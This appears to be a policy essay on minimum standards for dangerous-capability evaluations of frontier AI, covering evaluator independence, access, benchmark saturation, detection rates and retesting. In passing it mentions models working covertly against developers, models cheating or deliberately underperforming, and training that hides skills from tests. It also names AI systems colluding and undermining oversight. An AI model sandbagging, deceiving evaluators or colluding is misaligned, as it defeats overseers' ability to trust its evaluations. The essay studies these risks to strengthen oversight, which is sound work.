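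AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Section 2.2 requires that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator and any staff on the evaluation who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. The standard also includes the guideline of 20 business days for access.

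Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the rules on conflicts have large gaps. The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company in autumn 2026.
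- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

METR lists Cunningham among its technical staff. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own report, which disclosed the job talks, so METR appears to have gone further than the checklist required. The examples show that a completed checklist can leave out facts that many readers would want to know, though none shows that a past or future job changed a result.

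Section 2.2 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor that would benefit from a bad result. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

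Other fields have simple rules for such cases. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a competing company join a discussion, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. The second rule would suit AI evaluation because the field is small. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies. Excluding everyone who had worked at one would remove much of the expertise that good elicitation requires. A former employee could instead help design the tests and leave the verdict to colleagues.

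### Donors with a stake

METR does not accept funding from AI companies, or donations made by their employees or at their direction. It relies on foundations, individuals and the British AI Security Institute, among others, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that this kind of separation is incomplete, because wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the Forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. METR's rule on employees' donations wouldn't exclude a donor who had invested in an AI company but didn't work there.

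Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He compares the situation to oil companies being assessed by evaluators funded by charities that oil investors had set up. The comparison is fair about public trust, but it doesn't predict which errors the evaluators would make. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer a reassuring result. Many of the same charities support this work because they fear a catastrophe, which could push evaluators towards raising alarms. The first bias would lower sensitivity and the second would lower specificity. To detect both, an examiner would need some reference models known to be dangerous and some known to be safe.

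People involved in AEF-1 pointed Bak-Coleman to the standard after his first post, which led him to write a second. METR's published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. This works better for job offers than for donors, since even the evaluator may not know what a donor has invested in.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Six days after OpenAI's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 researchers and practitioners eventually signed. It sets out five conditions, on independence, variety of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

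Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One source said Anthropic's position had begun to change by 8 October. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

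The table compares the letter with terms that became public later. The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published on 15 October. The blogger thezvi quotes the OpenAI terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They cover agreements signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| The letter's condition | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
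|---|---|---|
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Others have more limited access | Four, each with its own topic |
| Evaluators control their findings, subject to limited redactions | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public | For Apollo, redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Access like that of senior staff | Similar to the company's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data, records and staff |
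| Candid conversations with staff | METR has asked for private interviews | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff say |

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to the letter's conditions, but other evaluators there have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third. SecureBio is in the first, although it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, where a missed capability could be especially harmful. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review, so readers may doubt a favourable review even if it is well justified.

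Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The letter allows payment that doesn't depend on the findings but rules out other significant business with the developer, so Accenture seems to fail the first condition.

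OpenAI's agreements are narrower than METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether such behaviour has appeared in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, a smaller task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

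Thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the promise, because evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The agreements also do little to show how accurate OpenAI's capability evaluations are, because the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Nobody will measure, for example, how often its biology tests miss a dangerous model.

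The letter's condition on retaliation covers lawsuits and loss of funding. A developer could still choose not to invite a critical evaluator back, which is the pressure that METR and Redwood described.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

An evaluator inside a company still relies on the company's staff to explain the records and point out what is missing. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR but did not explain what he had done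 wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing intellectual property.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company as saying it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI declined to argue the details in public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

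The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may avoid telling an evaluator about a worrying result, and the evaluator won't know what it has missed. The limit on what Apollo can publish from such conversations reduces their value further. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A written list of what staff may discuss with evaluators would protect honest employees as well as trade secrets.

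### What access does to the error rates

Evaluators often distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, they can only send prompts to a model and read its answers, so they may mistake a refusal for inability. Grey-box access adds some information or controls that ordinary users lack. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw written reasoning and a "railfree" version, which refuses less and so helps an evaluator find capabilities it would otherwise miss. The written reasoning can show that a model cheated or deliberately gave a wrong answer, which helps the evaluator avoid overestimating or underestimating its capabilities.

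White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An evaluator who has them can study the model's internal activity and train it further. Further training has recovered hidden skills in experiments with locked models. Information about the training data helps evaluators avoid overestimating a model's ability, because it can show that the model scored well only because it had seen the questions.

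More access doesn't help evaluators who lack the time or skill to use it. In the blind exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the investigators' sensitivity stayed at one in two even when they were allowed to train the models, partly because they ran out of time. A minimum standard that specified only the level of access would have counted this as a good evaluation.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that includes. Draft EU rules are more specific about the European Commission's own powers. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, the draft covers model weights, hosting infrastructure, inspection of the system's state and every level of access the developer's employees have. The AI Act mentions only access through programming interfaces and further technical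 means such as source code. Evaluators with a legal right to access would also face less pressure to please developers, since they wouldn't need an invitation.

Even when evaluators have very deep access, the public may get little evidence. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for a report published on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". An evaluator with access only to the finished models could not have made that comparison.

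But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That is a serious reason to withhold them from the public, but it doesn't rule out a second evaluator, who could review the full evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agreed.

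A proposed four-level scale called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) would tell readers what conclusions an audit can support. The lowest level is a time-limited audit, which can support a conclusion about what the auditor saw in that period. The highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company, so its conclusions should remain valid as the system changes and depend less on the company's honesty. OpenAI's agreements, with their fixed periods and selected records, are much closer to the bottom of this scale than the top. A higher level would make it harder for a company to hide something from an auditor, but the auditor would still need a test that can detect the capability being evaluated.

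### Who pays and who chooses

Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own reviewer. Bond issuers pay most of the agencies' fees and can take their business elsewhere. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later lost much of their value.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic resembles this model. METR, by contrast, takes no fee, but it accepts free use of the companies' models for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This can be worth a lot. At the $30,000 estimated earlier for 59 attempts at one long hacking task, a suite of 30 such tasks would cost $900,000. Even a developer that had never paid an evaluator could make its work much harder by ending free use.

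In one respect, AI evaluators are less accountable than rating agencies. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so anyone can compare an agency's ratings with what happened. But a capability that an evaluator misses may go unnoticed for years, or until someone uses it. Retesting cleared models and sending evaluators reference models would provide a record of how accurate their evaluations are.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would start the fund by bringing its founding members together and providing the initial money. Evaluators who depended on the fund would have less to fear from upsetting one company. But if the developers also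 ran the fund, they could still favour evaluators who caused the industry little trouble. A public body could collect the money and award the contracts instead.

The choice of evaluator may matter more than the source of the money. Suppose eight of ten evaluators each catch 90% of capable models and the other two catch 50%. A developer that always hired one of the weaker two would get 50% sensitivity, even if a neutral fund paid for the evaluations. If the fund assigned evaluators at random, average sensitivity would be 82%. Random assignment requires several qualified evaluators in each field, and developers would have to trust all of them with their secrets. Such a pool would be harder to maintain if evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time, a restriction that Reuters' sources said was under discussion.

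## Can a floor keep up with fast-changing capabilities?

Even an independent evaluator with full access needs tasks that are hard enough for the newest models, and a test can become too easy within months. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest problem set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI model had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The corrected set has 43 problems and the original had 50, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but that hardly matters for a rise this large in 14 months.

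### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A saturated test can still be useful. If a regulator had set a capability threshold at 50% on Tier 4, the test would correctly flag Astra. It stops being useful when the threshold is higher than anything it can measure.

METR's time-horizon suite had trouble keeping up with model capabilities in 2026. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and others that it fails, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of its time horizon, 12 hours, came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. On 8 May, METR warned on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

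In January, METR tried to stay ahead of model capabilities by increasing the number of tasks in its suite that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). But its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated". METR published results from much longer tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Between February and November, an evaluator relying on that suite couldn't have told whether a leading model had passed a threshold of, say, 30 hours.

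Safety evaluators need to measure low success rates, because a model that takes over a company network in one attempt out of ten is already dangerous. The suite runs out sooner at those rates than at 50%. The AI critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite runs out only if a 50% success rate is enough, and that it has plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. This is a good point about reliability at work, since Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success was about four hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

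### Two years is six doublings

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubling about every four months. At that rate, leading models would go from two-hour tasks to a 16-hour ceiling in three doublings, or one year. If regulators took two years to adopt a standard, task length would double six times in that period, from two hours to 128, or more than three working weeks.

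The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR has estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and, in January 2026, at 89 days for the period since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months with the new tasks, and reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Doubling time | Time from 2 hours to 16 hours | Growth in task length over two years |
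|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 11 times |
| 4 months | 12 months | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 11 months | about 100 times |
| 89 days | 9 months | about 300 times |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Even so, changing a four-month doubling time by 10% in either direction puts the time horizon's growth over two years anywhere from 44 to about 100 times. The horizons of individual models are less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to nearly five months of progress.

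Equal multiples of task length aren't always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily outside that range. The step from 2 hours to 16 therefore seems to be a real increase in difficulty, but a suite with only five tasks of 16 hours or more can't show whether the pattern continues to 128 hours.

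Naam argues that such charts exaggerate what models can do in real work. Internal company data suggest that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If dangerous abilities lag behind test scores in the same way, more flags will be false alarms. But a test can no longer measure improvement once scores reach its ceiling, however well models do in real work. Hacking may also resemble METR's tasks more than ordinary research does, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked.

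### What each kind of change breaks

A new model's abilities can exceed what a test's hardest tasks measure. The estimate of the test's sensitivity is also less trustworthy for a new model, because the examiner made it using reference models built from older systems, and a newer model's skill may be harder to bring out. Clearances become less reliable as the capability becomes more common.

Better tools and larger computing budgets mainly affect clearances that evaluators have already given. The prescribed harness, the token budget and the detection limit based on them can go out of date even if the model, the questions and the threshold stay the same, as GPT-5.6 Sol's near-tripled score on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, said in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* that researchers need to understand these improvements better to know when to test a model again.

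Existing floors remain valid for the dangers they cover, but they do not apply to new kinds of danger. A virology test with 90% sensitivity provides no evidence about a model's ability to evade human oversight. Open Philanthropy warned that existing benchmarks covered only some catastrophic risks, and asked for new benchmarks on undermining oversight and on mastering unfamiliar, hostile environments. Dangers can also arise from combinations of skills that developers test separately, such as long-term planning and colluding with other AI systems. Someone therefore has to be responsible for adding capabilities to the list that evaluations must cover.

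### A model of early warning

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how testing effort affects early warning. The model places every AI system on a single scale of danger and assigns each test to a level on that scale. A system always fails tests above its true level and may pass or fail those below. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test finds the capability, so it can be too low but never too high.

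The amount of effective testing at each level determines the detection rate, *k*. This is a rate per unit of the scale, not a percentage of models. If *k* is constant, the chance that a system has passed the threshold *y*\* and reached level *y* without any test showing it is

P(missed) = e^(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*))

Bova and colleagues compare a weak testing programme, with a rate of 0.5, and a strong one, with a rate of 2, for a threshold at level 5. When a system reaches level 6, the weak programme has a 61% chance of having missed the crossing, compared with 14% for the strong one. The average delay before detection is 1.5 units for the weak programme and 0.5 for the strong one, which would be six months and two months if one unit took four months.

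The results get worse when evaluators can't afford tests for the most dangerous systems. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 40% for the weak programme and 10% for the strong one. If the threshold is beyond the point where testing drops off, both programmes miss it more than 80% of the time.

Bova and colleagues also recommend dividing a limited budget between tests just ahead of current systems and tests at a distant threshold. Evaluators who test only just ahead of current systems fall further behind over time, because each underestimate makes them aim the next tests too low. Those who test only at the distant threshold don't see the trend towards it and may cut their budget because nothing seems to be happening. Starting late is expensive because evaluators have to build the same tests in less time and know less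 about how quickly the danger is growing.

The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that a real test's detection rate is hard to work out. They also assume that tests never raise false alarms, so in their analysis extra tests can only help. But a harmless model that takes 20 independent tests, each with 95% specificity, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

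The model also assumes that failure on harder tests is no evidence about how the system will do on easier ones, which makes its predictions too optimistic. If a poor harness lowers the score on every test, the tests will probably all miss the capability, and adding more tests with the same harness will help much less than the formula predicts.

### Training for a fixed test

A fixed public test becomes a worse measure of ability even if models don't improve, because developers can train on it. Its questions can contaminate training data by accident. Developers can also train to the test by deliberately having models practice similar tasks, which can raise a score much more than it raises the underlying ability.

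Outsiders often can't tell how much of a rise in a benchmark score comes from better capability and how much from training on the test problems. Open Philanthropy notes that leading models scored below 2% on FrontierMath when it first came out and that OpenAI later reported 25% for its model o3. OpenAI ran that test itself, used far more computing power and had access to the benchmark. The score alone can't rule out that OpenAI trained on the problems, though none of this shows that it did.

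A required test for dangerous capabilities reverses the incentive, because a developer gains from a low score. The developer could train a model to do badly on the published tasks, and on others like them, without removing the skill. This could happen unintentionally. Bova and colleagues warn that developers who suppress behaviour that looks dangerous may end up with models that have similar capabilities but are harder to catch. Unlike contamination, this kind of training causes evaluators to miss capabilities.

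Open Philanthropy and Canada's AI safety institute both recommend comparing a model's scores on public and private questions. A much lower public score would suggest that the developer trained against the test. The comparison needs many questions, because with 100 in each set and scores near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 14 points.

Using private questions also exposes them, because an evaluator who tests a model on someone else's servers has to send the questions there. When METR tests open models, it uses only providers that agree not to keep its private tasks. A neutral host that runs the models itself, as NIST's programme does, avoids this problem but still has to replace questions that leak.

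### Expiry dates and moving margins

The simplest way to retire an old test is to give its approval an expiry date. The doubling time suggests how long the approval should last. In January 2026 the best model on METR's suite managed tasks of about five hours, and the suite could measure up to 16 hours. If task length doubled every four months, the suite should have lasted between six and seven months, but METR issued its warning after little more than three.

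A trigger based on results would have worked better. For example, approval could end when the upper end of any model's interval passes the highest level that the test can measure reliably. Under that rule, METR's suite would have been retired before the warning, because Opus 4.6's upper limit was 66 hours. But neither rule produces a replacement test. Regulators would face great pressure to extend the old approval if releases had to stop until a new test was ready. If releases continued, the floor would lapse just as models became too strong for the test.

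Evaluators can't yet rely on AI to write replacement evaluations. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of those evaluations useful.

A regulator could instead require the hardest tasks to be longer, by a set margin, than those the best current model can complete. If they had to be eight times as long, the test would last a year at the four-month doubling rate. For a model with a 12-hour time horizon, that means 96-hour tasks, and people would have to attempt them to establish how long they take. With three people per task at $150 an hour, 30 such tasks would cost about $1.3 million. The required length would also be uncertain. Given the interval for Opus 4.6, eight times its time horizon could be anything from 40 to 528 hours.

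The best current model may also be secret. METR's investigation of Anthropic found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A margin above the best public model could already be too small to cover them. Forecasts might help, but even those by specialists can soon prove wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calls predictions about software engineering in 2026 "much too conservative" only a month after they were made on 14 January.

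A moving margin also tracks how far models have progressed rather than which capabilities are dangerous. If a 20-hour network attack is harmful enough to require safeguards, evaluators don't need 96-hour tasks to decide whether a model can carry out that attack.

Some tests have no maximum score. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first use, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six models had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. However, the comparison relies on a very uncertain estimate that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Few dangerous capabilities have a public contest that would provide even a rough estimate of human spending.

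### Fixing the method instead of the tasks

The aerospace standard of 90/95 doesn't specify a probe or type of crack, so engineers can keep it when inspection methods change. A floor for AI could similarly require 90% sensitivity on the examiner's current reference models, or 59 failed attempts before an evaluator clears a model on a task. The examiner would replace the models and tasks but keep the same numbers.

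If the skills in this year's replacement reference models are easier to find than those in last year's models, evaluators will meet the 90% requirement with weaker methods. The examiner could check for this by giving the same evaluators both sets in one round and comparing their detection rates, though this would double the work.

Each attempt also costs more on a longer task. The estimated cost of 59 attempts at AISI's network attack is $30,000. If token use grows in proportion to task length and prices stay the same, 59 attempts at a task 64 times as long would cost $1.9 million. METR makes six attempts at each task in its suite. That works for an average over many tasks, but a model that fails all six attempts at a single task could still plausibly have a success rate of up to 39% on it.

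### Buffers and repeat tests

A safety buffer is a warning level set below the capability threshold, so that developers prepare safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. In Bova and colleagues' model, a buffer of *b* units has a 1 − e^(−*kb*) chance of triggering a warning by the time a system reaches the real threshold. A 95% chance requires a buffer about 3/*k* units wide, which is 1.5 units for the strong programme and six for the weak one. Six units is more than the distance from zero to the threshold at 5. Regulators should therefore require a larger buffer when the test is less sensitive.

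A single release can use up a small buffer. Lee points out that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. That increase could have used up a buffer of one doubling. A buffer of two doublings would be safer, but at a rate of one doubling every four months, developers would have to treat models as dangerous eight months before they reached the threshold.

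Buffers and harder tasks do little about an old model that improves through better tools, unless someone retests it. It would be sensible to set the retest interval using the US Air Force's rule for cracks, which has inspectors return within half the time a missed crack would take to become critical. If better tools could bring a cleared model up to the threshold in a year, evaluators would retest it after six months. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how quickly tools improve, so regulators would have to start with a short interval and lengthen it if repeat tests found little change. They could also require an early retest whenever a new harness greatly improved the score of any similar model.

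Evaluators may not have time to retest models. METR says it typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon and may skip some releases. In mid-2026 its tracker still had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Retesting is also less useful for open models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Who can change the numbers

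Legislatures are too slow to revise tasks and token budgets themselves. Under SB 813, California's agency has until May 2027 to set its criteria for evaluators, nearly eight months after the governor signed the law. The length of tasks AI can complete would double about twice in that time. AB 1405's registration requirement starts in 2029, by which time task length would have doubled about seven times since the governor signed it, growing by a factor of about 128.

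A technical body with delegated powers could act faster. NIST is giving the public 90 days to comment on its latest draft, which is most of one doubling period, so for urgent changes a body could publish a new token budget immediately and take comments afterwards. Monitoring could follow the pace in FDA's advice to makers of COVID-19 tests, which is to check for new variants at least monthly.

Setting figures quickly makes it easier to adopt bad ones. NASA's table of flaw sizes included values that nobody had documented, and a body that revises its figures every few months could produce many more. It should publish the evidence for each figure or state that the figure is a judgement. Many people qualified to set these figures will have worked for AI developers, and outsiders may find it harder to notice industry pressure on a technical committee than on a public vote.

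The law could limit this risk by setting the maximum share of dangerous models that an evaluation may miss. Choosing that share takes judgement, as it did for COVID-19 tests, and elected officials are better placed to answer for the choice. The technical body could then change the tasks, harnesses, token budgets and reference models within weeks, but it would need the legislature's approval to let evaluations miss more dangerous models.

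## Should floors be required before deployment?

Before a legislature decides what share of dangerous models an evaluation may miss, it has to decide whether to require a floor at all. The case for one runs as follows:

1. Developers release models partly because tests for dangerous capabilities found nothing.
2. A weak test costs less than a strong one and is more likely to find nothing.
3. Developers choose the tests, or the conditions under which other people run them.
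4. Publishing the details of a weak test doesn't stop a developer from relying on it.
5. The law should therefore set a minimum that a test must meet before a clean result counts in favour of release.

Several people hold parts of the view that floors should be required before deployment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over outside evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Caban and Kaur propose numerical standards for the evidence behind a release. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, but such rules could take effect without any minimum standard for the tests that measure those capabilities.

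### Does the case for a floor hold up?

Developers do rely on evaluations that find no dangerous capabilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual reasoning: if evaluators can't get a model to do the stand-in tasks, the developer assumes the model is unlikely to be dangerous. OpenAI reasoned this way about the Critical level in biology. It couldn't do so in cybersecurity, because Astra had reached Critical, so the release depended on safeguards. But the evidence for safeguards also comes partly from failed attacks, and a weak attack can fail even when the safeguards are poor.

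A model that takes over a test network in 5% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing five times in a row, but only a 5% chance of failing 59 times in a row. At $500 an attempt, the price assumed earlier for AISI's network, a weak test of five attempts costs $2,500 and a strong test of 59 costs up to $29,500. Developers won't necessarily choose the weak test. OpenAI classed its own model as Critical and accepted delays as a result. A floor would matter most for a developer that is short of time or money, or doesn't realise how weak its test is.

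Developers also control much of the testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. But this control doesn't always make the tests worse. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have dismissed the score, but OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

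The weakest premise in the case for floors is that disclosure fails, because developers have hardly tried full disclosure. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. If insurers, customers and officials could see such figures, weak tests might lose their value without any legal minimum. However, OpenAI published Astra's system card at the same time as the model, so outside readers could object only after the release. That delay is tolerable for a flaw the developer can fix later, but much harder to accept if the model helps someone with a pathogen.

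The argument therefore supports a floor for the most dangerous capabilities, and only when the results are used to clear a model. If a model takes over a network on its second attempt, the evaluator doesn't need another 57 attempts to flag it. A developer that already treats its model as dangerous doesn't have to prove that its test would have caught the danger.

### Objections and replies

Some researchers doubt that anyone can measure evaluations well enough to regulate them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Measurement also requires many labelled cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that with 100 known positives, one could measure a sensitivity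 of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. That estimate is for software that looks for faults in test records, which people can label in large numbers, but nobody has 100 reference models with a dangerous skill.

Small errors in the assumptions can also have large effects. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) considers a developer with 500 versions of a model, only ten of which meet its standard for release. Each version takes 12 tests, and each test wrongly passes 30% of the bad versions and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. If the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a version that passes all 12 has a 94% chance of being acceptable. If the correlation is 0.4, that chance drops to 62%, and the expected number of bad versions that pass rises from 0.4 to 4.3. These figures are calculated from a mathematical model, not measured from real releases. Estimating the correlation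 requires versions already known to be good or bad, and public benchmark scores don't provide that information.

Not knowing a test's sensitivity is a good objection to requiring 90% sensitivity now, but a poor one to requiring 59 attempts, because anyone can count attempts. It is also a reason to give the test's clean results less weight, and a developer can't reasonably use it to defend the release.

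A number can also make people too confident. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, warn that a badly made safety case can amount to "paper safety", a document that gets a system approved without making anyone look for its dangers. A floor could have the same effect. An official who sees that a model passed a 59-attempt test may forget that the test covered one network and one harness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed and that appeared when it used a long-running model internally. These were failures of behaviour, not hidden capabilities, but running the old tests more times would not necessarily have revealed them.

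The best reply is that a clean result misleads people more when it is reported without a number. Kaur suggests that developers publish the strongest claim their test supports instead of just saying they saw no harm. For example, a clean run on 520 independent prompts can cut the odds that a model is risky by a factor of ten if the worrying rate of harm is 1%. If the worrying rate is 0.01%, the same run supports only the claim that the rate is probably below one in 174. A certificate that had to state such a claim would be harder to mistake for proof of safety.

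Minimums can turn into targets. Canada's AI safety institute raises this worry about rigid reporting rules, and it applies to floors too. An evaluator could stop at exactly 59 attempts, pick the easiest tasks that qualify, or choose a statistic that makes the result look better. Caban found that 11 of 55 papers on AI agents used a measure of agreement that didn't fit their study design, even though they had no legal incentive to report a high value. Secret tasks and reference models would make gaming harder, as would naming the statistic in advance.

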